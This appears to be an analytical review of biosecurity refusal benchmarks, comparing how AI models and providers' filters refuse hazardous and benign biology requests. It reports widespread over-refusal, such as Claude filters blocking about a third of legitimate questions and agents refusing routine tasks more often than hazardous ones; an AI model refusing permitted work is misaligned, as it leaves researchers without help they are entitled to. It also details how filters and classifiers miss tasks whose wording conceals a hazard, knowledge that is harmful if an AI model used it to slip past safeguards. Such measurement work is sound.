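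Three of the four had moved by 12 points or more, though their names had not changed. With 398 prompts and ten runs of each, chance can't explain shifts of that size. Google had evidently put a filter in front of Gemini, since none of the model's refusals in May came from a filter at the provider's interface and almost all of them did by July. The balance between provider and model refusals also changed for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, but the paper doesn't identify what the two companies altered.

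A refusal score therefore describes an access path on a particular day. The confidence intervals in such papers cover randomness in the replies, but not later changes to a provider's filter. The ranking of the 52 models also mixes dates, since the first runs took place between 6 April and 24 June. RefusalBench was also run in May, so its results for Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been out of date by July. In August 2026, Anthropic said that one update had cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its own testing.

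Differences in access matter as much as dates. SecureBio ran BioTIER on the pre-release GPT-5.5 in April with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The model refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4 did with filters on, and SecureBio declined to conclude how it would behave once deployed. Safeguards also affect tests of ability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older models in the same family on biology benchmarks because providers have added safeguards that refuse the tasks.

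To keep up with these changes, SecureBio publishes its scores on a public dashboard and keeps a tracker for BioTIER. Its more recent *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. It also had the best score of any model SecureBio had tested on three of four biology knowledge benchmarks. This more capable model refused somewhat less than GPT-5 had in April, though OpenAI may have set different filters for a trusted group than for the public.

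### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

In the first runs, the trade-off looks real across models. Every model that refused more than 90% of restricted requests was a heavily safeguarded Claude model, and each answered fewer than 90% of the benign requests.

In the July runs, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points on correct refusal while its score for answering benign questions changed by at most about two points. The authors take this as evidence that a model can be made safer without becoming less useful, and SecureBio calls the trade-off "real but bounded".

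Gemini's gain is good evidence that a badly protected model can improve with little loss of usefulness, but weaker evidence about the top of the range. At 73.5%, Gemini had only reached the level that GPT-5 already held in April with almost no needless refusals. In BioTIER's data, the loss of usefulness appears above 90%, a level Gemini has never reached. The benign set may also be too easy to reveal small losses, since most models score close to 100% on it. Part of Gemini's gain comes from refusing dual-use prompts that, under the authors' own policy, verified scientists should be able to get answered, so any harm the new filter did to those scientists is scored as an improvement.

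Differences among the Claude models are better evidence for the top of the range. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 refused almost the same share of restricted requests (95.5% and 94.9%), but Opus 4.7 answered only 78.7% of the benign prompts, while Opus 4.8 answered between 86% and 89%. Opus 4.7 was at least seven points less useful, with almost no added safety that BioTIER can measure. Some of the loss of usefulness at the top was therefore avoidable with methods Anthropic already had, but we don't know how many of the 11% to 14% of benign prompts that Opus 4.8 left unanswered could also be answered without weakening the safeguards.

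A test by LatchBio, a company that makes software for analysing biological data, suggests that a different design might help. LatchBio reports that Grok 4.6 itself recognised malicious intent in biology tasks without wrongly refusing any legitimate ones, whereas most other models relied on separate moderation. LatchBio used its own tasks, so the result can't be placed on BioTIER's scale. The figures for Grok 4.20 describe an older model than the one LatchBio tested.

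### Answers from more permissive models

A user refused by one model may still get an answer from another. Marshall and colleagues counted how many of the 398 restricted prompts at least one of the 52 models answered. They counted a prompt as answered if a model refused it in no more than six of ten runs, so a user might have had to ask more than once. The most permissive model alone answered 379 prompts (95.2%). Adding the other models raised the total to only 388, and no model answered the remaining ten.

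The extra models added so little because models that refuse a lot mostly refuse the same prompts as models that refuse a little, plus more. Grok was a partial exception, refusing a somewhat different selection from models with similar scores. The four models rerun in July, all closed systems from leading developers, together answered about 60% of the restricted prompts, and Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total.

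Marshall and colleagues conclude that developers need a shared minimum standard for what to refuse, since a strict policy at one company protects little if a comparable model elsewhere has none. This argument is weak where it assumes the models are comparable, because the most permissive ones in the study were mostly older, smaller or open-weight. SecureBio estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability, but the 52 also include weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. How much the permissive models add to the risk of an attack depends on how useful their answers are to the person who gets them.

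BioTIER doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate, complete or usable. The judges checked only whether the requested information was present. A confident answer with a mistake in a crucial step counts the same as a correct one, so the 379 answers may include many that would mislead anyone who relied on them. BioTIER therefore describes its refusal score as a measure of policy that sets an upper limit on access to information. Even that limit holds only for plain requests, because the test did not include disguised requests, long conversations or languages other than English. SecureBio plans to grade the quality of the answers in a later version and to examine what users lost when they were wrongly refused.

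## BioSecBench-Refusal and the source of refusals in agents

RefusalBench and BioTIER grade a model's reply to a single message. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, opening files, running code and reading the results. A provider's filter can stop it at any step, and the agent can discover facts about the task that aren't in its instructions. Wintermute and colleagues published BioSecBench-Refusal in July 2026 to test refusals in agents and record whether each came from the provider or the model.

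### The tasks and the agents

Fourteen subject experts wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 hazardous ones, which look like ordinary research but have a biosecurity hazard hidden in the attached data. Ideally, an agent would complete all 61 routine tasks and refuse all 46 hazardous ones. The two sets are not matched task by task, so the difference between their refusal rates does not measure the same selectivity as RefusalBench's triples.

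Every agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, adds its own instructions, and passes back the result of each step. The study tested 16 pairings of model and harness. Each pairing ran every task three times, and the study scored 4,627 of the resulting 5,136 runs.

The harness is part of the access path, because changing it can change the refusal rate even when the model stays the same. *BioSecBench-Function*, a later benchmark from the same group (Wang, Xu and colleagues), found that Claude Opus 5 refused 17% of runs under Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 9% under Mini-SWE-Agent.

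The group works at LatchBio, which built BioSecBench-Refusal with a partner, American Wetware. LatchBio sells biology software, which is less useful when the models behind it refuse. LatchBio also offers AI developers benchmarks, audits and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack), according to its *Scaling AI in Biology Responsibly*. It could gain from showing that safeguards block too much and from showing that they miss real threats.

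### Tracing a refusal to its source

A provider refusal leaves a signature in the record of a run, such as a particular error, stop code or fixed message, so researchers can search for the signatures they know for each model and harness. A model refusal has no fixed form, since an agent might decline at once or examine the data for several steps before stopping. Identifying one requires judging the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and outputs. In BioSecBench-Function, a language model made this judgment.

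The signatures do not identify the source of a refusal with certainty. Anthropic describes the stop code "refusal" in one part of its documentation as a sign that a classifier intervened, but in its guide for agent developers as the simplest way to detect that the model declined. If the model's own refusals ever produce this code, a count based on signatures would wrongly attribute them to the filter.

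Account history could also affect the count. OpenAI may run extra biology checks based on both the request and the account's recent activity. With GPT-5, OpenAI began returning errors to organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests. A laboratory that sends thousands of benchmark runs from one account might therefore see more blocks than a biologist who sends a few requests. Three runs of one task may also not be independent.

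BioSecBench-Function provides the most detailed count. It asks agents to work out from published data what viruses, bacteria and toxins do, for example whether a new variant escapes an antibody. Adding up the results of its 22 pairings by provider gives the following totals:

| Provider | Runs | Refusals | From the provider's filter | From the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,664 | 837 (31.4%) | 832 | 5 |
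| Anthropic | 2,331 | 573 (24.6%) | 573 | 0 |
| Google | 999 | 39 (3.9%) | 38 | 1 |
| xAI | 1,332 | 9 (0.7%) | 0 | 9 |

Filters produced 99% of refusals. For Anthropic, this supports what RefusalBench had inferred from its filter markers. Providers sometimes block a single command or its output. On xAI's system, the agent can continue after such a block, and Wang and colleagues did not count the block as a refusal if the run continued. xAI's filter may therefore have blocked some steps even though its refusal count was zero.

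### Refusal rates on the two sets

In BioSecBench-Refusal, refusal rates across the 16 pairings ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous tasks. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. Nearly every pairing refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, whereas a safeguard should refuse hazardous tasks more often.

Refusal rates on hazardous and routine tasks had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 pairings, so an agent that refused many hazardous tasks usually refused many routine ones too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* interprets this as a sign that the surface text of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. But a correlation across systems can't identify the trigger. A lower threshold for refusing, a longer list of sensitive topics or general caution in the model would also raise both rates. The pairings include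 repeated models and shared filters, so they amount to fewer than 16 independent cases. OR-Bench found a similar correlation outside biology.

Provider refusals outnumbered model refusals in most pairings. With GPT-5.5, for example, the provider's filter refused 40% of routine tasks, while the model refused only 4% after the agent had begun to reason.

### What an early block hides

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter stopped 40 of every 100 routine tasks. The model refused four of the 60 that reached it, or about 7%. Because the model received only the tasks that passed the filter, these figures don't mean that the filter is ten times as strict as the model.

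Nobody knows how the model would have responded to the 40 blocked tasks, which never reached it. Its refusal rate on the whole set would have been 4% if it had accepted all of them and 44% if it had refused them all. The blocked tasks probably looked riskier than the rest, so the model might well have refused more than 7% of them, but these results can't narrow the range further.

The two rates therefore don't measure the two safeguards independently. If OpenAI loosened its filter, more tasks would reach the model and the model would probably refuse more of them, even though it hadn't changed. A low count of model refusals could come from a permissive model or from a filter that stops most of the tasks the model would have refused. The same problem affects any downstream safeguard.

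Early blocks also make it harder to interpret refusals of hazardous tasks. If a filter stops a run before anything has read the attached data, the block can't be a response to the hazard in that data, but the benchmark still counts it as correct. Some of the strictest models' apparent success may therefore be accidental.

Evidence from a newer model suggests that such early blocks are common. When LatchBio ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost instantly, suggesting that an input filter caused them. On its other biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the analysis had started, typically after four commands. By then the filter could have been reacting to the data or the agent's own work as well as the user's request.

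A provider could find out what its filter hides by running the same tasks with the filter off. SecureBio had that kind of access to the pre-release GPT-5.5, but most outside researchers do not get it.

### Asking the agent to judge the task

Wintermute and colleagues also tried a second framing, in which the agent judges on biosecurity grounds whether to accept the task instead of carrying it out. They used this framing to test whether reasoning about a task helps an agent recognise a concealed threat.

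GPT-5.5, running under a harness called Pi, refused 60% of routine tasks in this framing. The filter accounted for 40 percentage points and the model for the other 20. The filter's share was the same as when the agent had to do the work, which suggests that the filter responded to the content of the task and very little to what the user wanted done with it.

LatchBio reports that GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of hazardous tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to do them. It concludes that reasoning may improve risk assessment, but calls the estimates preliminary because the filters left the agents few decisions to make.

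The refusal counts are small even before allowing for the filters. Each pairing has at most 138 hazardous runs (46 tasks with three runs each), so 13% is about 18 refusals, and the higher figures are about 20 to 27. Runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so refusals on three more tasks could account for the largest improvement.

The routine tasks give another reason for doubt. GPT-5.5's own refusals rose by 16 points, from 4% to 20% of routine tasks, which is more than twice the largest gain on hazardous tasks. As a share of the routine tasks that reached it, they rose from about 7% to 33%. An agent that refused more tasks of every kind when told to look for danger would produce the same pattern without being any better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones.

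### Whether filters react to wording

LatchBio argues that refusals depend on the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology. Its main evidence is that agents refused routine tasks more often, and that this gap widened between biosafety level 1 and level 3. Level 4 had too few tasks to show whether the trend continued.

The benchmark's design explains part of this gap. The routine tasks are full of words that might trigger a filter, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning terms. A filter that reads only the instructions would tend to do badly on this test even if it worked well on live traffic, where hostile users may often use more revealing language. The widening gap has a similar weakness, because a routine task on a more dangerous organism is likely to name it, while a hazardous task may be worded to hide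 it. The results are good evidence that wording can mislead a safeguard, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

Other benchmarks complicate the argument. The matched prompts in RefusalBench show that a protein's name alone can trigger a refusal, but a toxin's name is also real information about risk. Google's new filter for Gemini 3.1 Pro allowed nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions, even those close to restricted topics, which would be hard to do with a simple keyword list. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every run of a task whose wording concealed its purpose.

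To look at one kind of filter more closely, LatchBio tested six openly available classifiers on their own, without a model or harness behind them. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* used 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from the benchmark and placed the attached data directly in the text that each classifier read. Four of the six performed as follows:

| Classifier | Hazardous tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
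|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | more than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Of these four, only Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged hazardous tasks more often than routine ones, and it seems to have done so for the wrong reasons. It applied its category for weapons of mass harm 34 times to routine tasks and three times to hazardous ones. It caught most of the hazards under a category for misuse of code, perhaps because those tasks contained scripts or sequence files. Mistral's Shieldstral gives each text a score. A randomly chosen hazardous task has only a 41% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen routine one, so no threshold could make the classifier useful on this set.

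The routine tasks that the classifiers flagged most often all named a recognisable disease or hazard, such as malaria, Ebola or *Salmonella*. Five of the six classifiers flagged a project on malaria control. This fits the idea that names trigger refusals, but a proper test would change only the name.

gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that writes out its reasoning, offers a further clue about deliberation. When it correctly flagged a hazardous task, it had written a median of 343 words, against 141 when it missed one. But it also wrote more when it wrongly flagged a routine task (321 words) than when it correctly passed one (202). Longer reasoning went with refusal in both sets, much as GPT-5.5 refused more routine tasks when asked to judge them. LatchBio suggests that the classifier needed the extra reasoning to find hidden threats but used it on routine tasks to talk itself into refusing.

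Several of these classifiers were built for general content moderation, and none could use tools to analyse the data. They are also not the filters that protect ChatGPT or Claude, and LatchBio warns against applying the results to the large providers' complete safeguards. The test does show that giving a classifier the evidence is not enough if the classifier can't interpret it.

### Grok 4.6 and the role of the model

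Grok 4.6 is the main exception to the pattern of models refusing routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), it refused 59.2% of hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones, and no other model LatchBio tested exceeded 50% on both. LatchBio reports that nearly all of these refusals came from the model itself, after it examined the task. For example, Grok tended to help neutralise toxins but to decline to redesign them.

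This result bears on the argument about wording, because Grok should also have shown the reversed gap if the benchmark's construction made it inevitable. Instead, Grok reached the data and could tell the two sets apart to some extent, which suggests that early filters on other systems may be blocking useful judgement as well as useful work. Those models would not necessarily do as well as Grok if their filters were removed.

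Grok is still far from reliable. It missed roughly two in five of the hazards and did not complete about 35% of the routine tasks. If all the incomplete tasks were refusals, the difference between its two refusal rates would be about 24 percentage points. LatchBio's finding that Grok made no wrongful refusals comes from its other biology benchmarks, not these tasks. Exceeding 50% on both measures is a low bar, since an agent that refused at random half the time would score about 50% on each.

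The improvement may also be partly specific to this benchmark. LatchBio says that earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did considerably worse, so xAI changed the system between tests. The company also says in a job advertisement, *Bioinformatics Engineer* (2026), that AI developers use its benchmarks to train models as well as evaluate them. There is no evidence that xAI trained Grok on these tasks, but new tasks written by another group would better test whether Grok's judgement carries over to hazards it has not seen.

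## Separating a provider's refusals from those of an added safeguard

Suppose a university builds a biology assistant on Claude, adds its own moderator, and wants to know whether the moderator helps. Testing the finished assistant won't show this, because Anthropic's filter may have blocked the dangerous requests before they reached the moderator. Mahato proposes a way to separate the two contributions that requires only recording, for each request, whether the provider blocked it and whether the added safeguard then intervened.

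The work is a single-author preprint from New York University. Mahato describes its safeguards as diagnostic examples, not production defences. The arithmetic holds for any safeguard, but the measurements apply only to the few Mahato tested.

### How the split works

When the provider lets a prompt through, the added safeguard reads the prompt and the model's draft answer, chooses an action, and gives a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a set threshold, the system ignores the action and delivers the draft unchanged.

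For any one prompt, let P equal 1 if the provider blocked it and 0 if not. Let D equal 1 if the added safeguard intervened and 0 if not, with D = 0 whenever the provider has already blocked the prompt. The final intervention, I, is then

I = P + (1 − P)D

If P is 1, the second term disappears and I is 1. If P is 0, I equals D.

The next step is to average over a group of prompts. Let p be the share of the group that the provider blocks. Let q be the share that the provider lets through and the added safeguard then stops. Both are shares of the whole group and no prompt falls into both, so the total intervention rate is p + q. Selectivity, the dual-use rate minus the benign rate, is therefore

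S = [p(dual) + q(dual)] − [p(benign) + q(benign)]

Rearranging the four terms gives

S = [p(dual) − p(benign)] + [q(dual) − q(benign)]

The first bracket is the provider term, the selectivity the access path would have if the added safeguard allowed everything. The second is the downstream term, the change in selectivity from adding the safeguard. The two terms add up exactly to S for any prompts and any threshold.

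The added safeguard can stop only prompts that the provider lets through, so q(dual) can't exceed 1 − p(dual). If a provider blocks 90% of dual-use prompts, the safeguard can add at most 10 percentage points of selectivity. It can also easily reduce selectivity by stopping benign prompts that the provider allowed.

### The provider floor

The same algebra applies to legitimate requests. The benign intervention rate is B = p + q, and since q can't be negative, B can't be lower than p, the provider floor. If this floor is above a deployer's intervention budget, no threshold on the added safeguard can bring the access path within budget, because even a safeguard that never acts leaves the provider's blocks in place.

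In Study 1 of the preprint, Mahato measured the floor on 181 questions from Bio Over-Refusal, a public dataset of biology questions that its creator labelled as legitimate.

| Model | Legitimate questions the provider blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0% |

Mahato's main budget was 20%, so both Claude models exceeded it before any added safeguard acted. Mahato tried six safeguards on each model, and the result was the same for all six.

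The size of the floor depends on which questions count as legitimate. Anthropic's filter blocked 60 of the 181 questions for Opus 4.8 and 58 for Sonnet 4.6. Forty of the 181 are in the dataset's most sensitive permitted tier, and human reviewers had not yet checked how well they agreed on the labels. In the case most favourable to Anthropic, the filter correctly blocked all 40. For Opus 4.8, that would leave 20 blocked questions among the other 141, a floor of about 14%, which is within the budget. Mahato doesn't report how many of the 40 the filter blocked.

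The share of benign requests a provider blocks depends on the kind of work people do. For Claude Opus 4.5, the provider blocked 45% of RefusalBench's benign protein-design prompts but none of the 107 questions in a test sample from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary research tasks. A deployer therefore has to measure this baseline on requests like those its own users send.

The floor can also change over time. When Weidener and colleagues ran the RefusalBench prompts in May 2026, Sonnet 4.6 refused 32% of the benign ones and Opus 4.5 refused 33%. Mahato ran the same prompts in July and August and recorded provider blocks on 57% and 45%, respectively, not counting refusals the models wrote themselves. Anthropic may have tightened its filter between the two runs, but Mahato's different standing instructions, and possibly a different hosting service, could also have contributed to the increase.

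### What two safeguards added to Claude Opus 4.5

Study 2 reused RefusalBench's 47 matched sets of prompts with new models and new responses. Mahato placed several safeguards behind Opus 4.5, and two of them met Mahato's preset criteria. One was a lexical filter, a set of fixed rules that score certain expressions in the request and the layout of the draft answer. The other was a moderator built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and instructed to choose the least restrictive action that would prevent dangerous practical help.

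| Access path | Dual-use prompts stopped | Benign prompts stopped | S, in points | Added by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 | – |
| Provider and lexical filter | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 | 0.0 |
| Provider and Gemini moderator | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | 51.1 | −4.3 |

The provider term is 47/47 − 21/47 = 26/47, or 55.3 percentage points. The lexical filter stopped none of the 26 benign prompts that reached it, so its downstream term is zero. The moderator's path stopped two of those 26, so its downstream term is −2/47, or −4.3 points.

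The lexical filter approved every draft on these prompts, but someone who saw only the final actions would think that both safeguards were fairly selective and that the lexical filter was better. Youden's J, which equals S here, would be 0.553 for the lexical filter's path and 0.511 for the other. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dual-use prompts stopped and the share of benign prompts allowed, would be 77.7% and 75.5%. Any software that approved every draft would also have scored 0.553 and 77.7%.

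A university that mistakenly credited its lexical filter with stopping all 47 dual-use prompts might feel safe moving to a cheaper model, or might not worry when Anthropic narrowed its own filter. It would then lose the protection that the provider's blocks had supplied, and its tests would not have revealed this risk.

Mahato separated the provider's refusals from the safeguard's after seeing the results and had not preregistered this analysis. That matters less here than for most post hoc analyses, because this one only counts which component stopped each prompt, which leaves little room for choosing a method that favors a particular result.

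### The same safeguards behind Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google blocked none of the 47 dual-use prompts and none of the 47 benign ones sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the provider term was zero and every draft reached the added safeguards. The Gemini moderator added 6.4 points of selectivity, a net difference of three prompts out of 47, and the lexical filter added 2.1 points, a net difference of one.

To estimate how much of this could be chance, Mahato repeatedly drew 47 sets at random from the original 47, allowing repeats, and recalculated S each time. The lower confidence bounds were −12.8 points for the moderator and −17.0 for the filter, so neither gain can be distinguished from zero. The bounds are strict because they allow for six comparisons at once, but they are also wide enough that a real gain of 10 or 15 points could have gone undetected. The result therefore doesn't show that the safeguards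 were useless.

The provider's zero is expected under Google's default settings. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. They cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, with no category specific to biology. The filters that developers can't switch off mainly cover child sexual abuse material and personal information. If a developer switched on the filter for dangerous content, its blocks would count in the provider term even though the developer had chosen the threshold, so the boundary between the provider and the added safeguard is partly a matter of convention.

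Study 1 offers some evidence that a downstream safeguard can contribute a lot to selectivity. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, a moderator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a selectivity of 59.6 points, all of it attributable to the moderator because the provider again blocked none of the matched prompts. At the same threshold, the moderator intervened on only 3.3% of a held-out set of legitimate questions. However, Mahato designed this analysis after inspecting the data and presents the result as a hypothesis for later studies to test.

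The choice of moderator made a great difference. Given the same instructions and the same Gemini 3.5 Flash drafts, the Gemini moderator reached a selectivity of only 2.5 points. Across all four models in Study 1, both moderators gave a usable decision on 1,664 drafts. The Gemini moderator allowed 508 of these where the Claude moderator would have intervened, and the two agreed on only 13 refusals. Mahato also tried an established toxicity classifier from IBM, which had no selectivity on Gemini 3.5 Flash or o4-mini at the chosen thresholds. Much of the text was too long for the classifier to process in full, so the test may not have been fair.

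### Replies that the software could not read

The Gemini moderator's −4.3 points on Opus 4.5 came from malformed replies, not from bad judgement about biology. Mahato required each moderator to reply with a score and an action in a strict format that software could read. Of the Gemini moderator's 240 replies on Opus 4.5 drafts, 231 were readable, and all of those were "allow". The other nine were malformed, and the two that concerned benign prompts are the two extra stops in the table.

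Mahato's rule counts a malformed moderator reply as an intervention if the prompt is benign and gives it no credit if the prompt is dual-use. Unreadable output is a real problem for deployers, and penalising it prevents a faulty safeguard from looking good. But the rule applies the worse outcome to both kinds of prompt, which no single policy would do. When the moderator failed, a deployed system would either always block the answer or always deliver it. If it delivered the answer, the Gemini moderator's downstream term on Opus 4.5 would be 0.0 instead of −4.3.

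The effect was much larger for the Claude moderator. In Study 2 it gave malformed replies on 62% of the Opus 4.5 drafts and 71% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash drafts. Its path on Opus 4.5 had a total selectivity of 10.6 points, which implies a downstream term of −44.7, yet every readable decision it made there was to allow the draft. On Gemini 2.5 Flash its selectivity was −72.3 points, entirely because of malformed replies on benign prompts, since the system ignored every valid intervention at the threshold used for that figure. These numbers are a misleading measure of how well the moderator understands biology, since it had the best result in Study 1 with the same instructions.

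About 17% of the Gemini moderator's replies on Gemini 2.5 Flash were malformed. The reported gain of 6.4 points is therefore a worst case, and either of the two realistic policies would give a gain at least as high. How much higher depends on how the malformed replies were distributed between dual-use and benign prompts. In Study 1, the same moderator's selectivity on o4-mini could range from 27.7 to 51.1 points, depending on whether its malformed replies counted as approvals or interventions.

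### Which refusals count as the provider's

The provider term doesn't include refusals that the model writes. According to the appendices, Mahato counts a provider refusal when a response has no visible text and a code marking it as a refusal, or when the system reports that an input filter stopped the prompt. If the model writes "I can't help with that", the software treats the sentence as a draft answer and passes it to the added safeguard. The safeguard will presumably allow it because it is harmless, so the study will record no intervention even though the user received a refusal.

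For Claude, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* supports this way of counting. It lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text, without the stop code that marks a classifier block. The code doesn't prove that a filter acted, but Mahato's repeated runs suggest that few or none of the model's own refusals carried it. When Mahato put a subset of the prompts to Opus 4.5 three times, the wording of the draft changed on 58% of them, but whether the provider refused never changed. A fixed filter reading the prompt would give the same result each time, while the model's own refusals would probably vary on some borderline prompts.

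In Study 1, the provider also blocked 27 of the 47 benign prompts and all 47 dual-use prompts for both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. These matching counts suggest a shared filter, as do the similar rates across Claude models in RefusalBench.

"Provider" still includes more than Anthropic, because the Claude requests also went through a university gateway and Google's cloud service. A block by any of the three would look much the same in the data. The Gemini requests used the same cloud service and were not blocked on the matched prompts, so Anthropic's filter is by far the most likely source.

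Two details could make the count of provider refusals inaccurate. A filter can cut an answer off partway, so a few words may appear before the refusal code, as in an example in Anthropic's documentation. Under Mahato's stricter definition, which requires the visible text to be empty, such a response would not count as a provider refusal. Anthropic also plans to extend the refusal code to other types of refusal. If it applies the code to refusals written by the model, researchers will no longer be able to distinguish them from the filter's refusals by the code alone, and will need the more detailed explanation that Anthropic now sends with it.

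Even collecting the code takes some care. Mahato's first version of the collection software read only the visible text and missed the field that reports a refusal. Mahato stopped the first two attempts after a few prompts, discarded the results and began again. A less careful study might have recorded the blocks as technical failures. Or it might have counted empty replies as refusals, as BioTIER does, without distinguishing blocks from faults.

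Leaving out the model's own refusals makes the benign intervention rate too low wherever a model declines harmless requests in words. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of zero on the 47 dual-use prompts doesn't mean that the model answered all of them. Marshall and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly a tenth of BioTIER's restricted requests, and neither of Mahato's terms would count such refusals.

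The formula could accommodate them. Let M equal 1 if the model refuses in words and 0 if not. Then

I = P + (1 − P)M + (1 − P)(1 − M)D

and selectivity splits into three terms instead of two, by the same steps as before. The difficulty is measuring M. Someone, or another language model, has to read each draft and decide whether it is a refusal, which brings back the grading disputes that Mahato's use of recorded codes avoids.

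### Why the split is not a causal estimate

The formula attributes a refusal to whichever component acts first. A perfect moderator, which stops every dual-use prompt and no benign one, would have a selectivity of 100 points on its own. Behind Anthropic's filter on Opus 4.5, its downstream term would be 0.0, the same as that of the lexical filter that did nothing, because none of the 47 dual-use prompts would reach it. Study 2 therefore does not test the value of either safeguard against dual-use requests on Opus 4.5.

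The provider term isn't a causal estimate either. If Anthropic switched off its filter, the model or the added safeguard might stop some of the prompts the filter now blocks, so the access path would not necessarily lose all 55.3 points. Mahato describes the split as accounting over observed actions and makes no claim about what would have happened otherwise.

This matters most for a safeguard that a deployer installs as a backup to catch what the provider misses, perhaps after the provider's filter changes or when it fails to recognise a request. If the test prompts trigger no such failures, the split will show that the backup contributed nothing to this test. Removing the backup on that basis would be a mistake, because the test doesn't show whether it would work when needed.

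Separating an added safeguard's refusals from the provider's requires dual-use prompts that the provider lets through. The simplest way is to run the safeguard behind a model with no provider filter, as Mahato did with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a safeguard that reads draft answers may behave differently when another model writes them. Another way is to find prompts that get past the provider's filter. In a later study with different prompts, 12 of 104 riskier ones got past the provider on Opus 4.5, a small but usable number. Mahato suggests that a convincing test would require the same added safeguard to show a positive downstream term, beyond what chance could explain, behind models from two different providers. No safeguard in Study 2 showed this behind even one provider's model.

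## Choosing a threshold under a limit on benign interventions

A university that adds its own moderator to a commercial model has to choose the score at which the moderator acts. In Mahato's method, the deployer first limits how often the whole access path may intervene on legitimate users, then picks the lowest threshold that stays within this intervention budget on the test data. Mahato mainly uses a budget of 20%, and also tries 10% to check how much the results depend on that choice. Mahato doesn't claim that either figure is an acceptable level of social or biological risk.

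### How the procedure works

In Study 1, Mahato split the 181 legitimate questions of Bio Over-Refusal into 90 for choosing thresholds and 91 for testing the chosen ones. The 22 candidate thresholds run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, plus 1.01. No score can exceed 1, so a threshold of 1.01 turns off the added safeguard.

For each candidate threshold, Mahato counted the questions on which the access path intervened, including those the provider blocked. He then computed an upper confidence bound, which the true intervention rate exceeds only with a small stated probability, and required that bound to fit within the budget. This requirement matters because a safeguard that stops 16 of 90 questions (18%) could easily have a true rate of 22%, and anyone who tries many thresholds may find one that meets the budget by luck. If no threshold qualifies, the system is infeasible at that budget, as Claude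 Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 were because of their provider floors.

If several thresholds qualify, Mahato takes the lowest. Lowering the threshold can only add interventions, so the lowest qualifying threshold intervenes on every request, dangerous or benign, that a higher one would. It therefore gives the most protection the safeguard can offer within the limit on benign interventions.

A threshold that meets the limit on benign interventions may still be a poor choice, because the limit doesn't take selectivity into account. Behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, the lexical filter met the limit at a threshold of 0.60 and stopped none of the held-out legitimate questions. But on RefusalBench's matched prompts, its selectivity at that threshold was −4.3 points, worse than the zero it would have scored if switched off.

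### One bound worked through

Mahato uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the binomial distribution, the same distribution that describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Suppose the access path stops k of n questions. The bound C is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of exactly a, the error allowance:

P(Binomial(n, C) ≤ k) = a

For one threshold and 95% confidence, a is 0.05. But Study 1 has 528 bounds, one for each of 22 thresholds for each of 24 pairs of model and safeguard (four models with six safeguards each). If each bound had a 5% chance of error, some would probably be wrong. Mahato therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of bounds, so a is 0.05/528, or about 0.000095. The chance that any of the 528 bounds is too low is then at most 5%.

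If the access path stops none of the 90 questions, the formula reduces to (1 − C)^90 = 0.000095, and C is 9.8%. The same calculation for higher counts gives the following bounds:

| Questions stopped, of 90 | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 20.1% |

A system can stop no benign questions under a 10% limit on benign interventions, and at most four under a 20% limit. To meet the 20% limit, its observed intervention rate must be below 5%.

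The limit allows so few stops that one question can change which threshold is chosen. Mahato's original analysis covered 16 pairs and gave the Claude moderator behind o4-mini a threshold of 0.35, with a selectivity of 57.4 points. When Mahato later extended the comparison to 24 pairs, the correction became stricter, and the same data gave a threshold of 0.75 and a selectivity of 27.7 points. The bounds imply that the moderator had stopped five of the 90 questions at 0.35, which narrowly meets a 20% limit under the correction for 16 pairs but narrowly misses it under the correction for 24.

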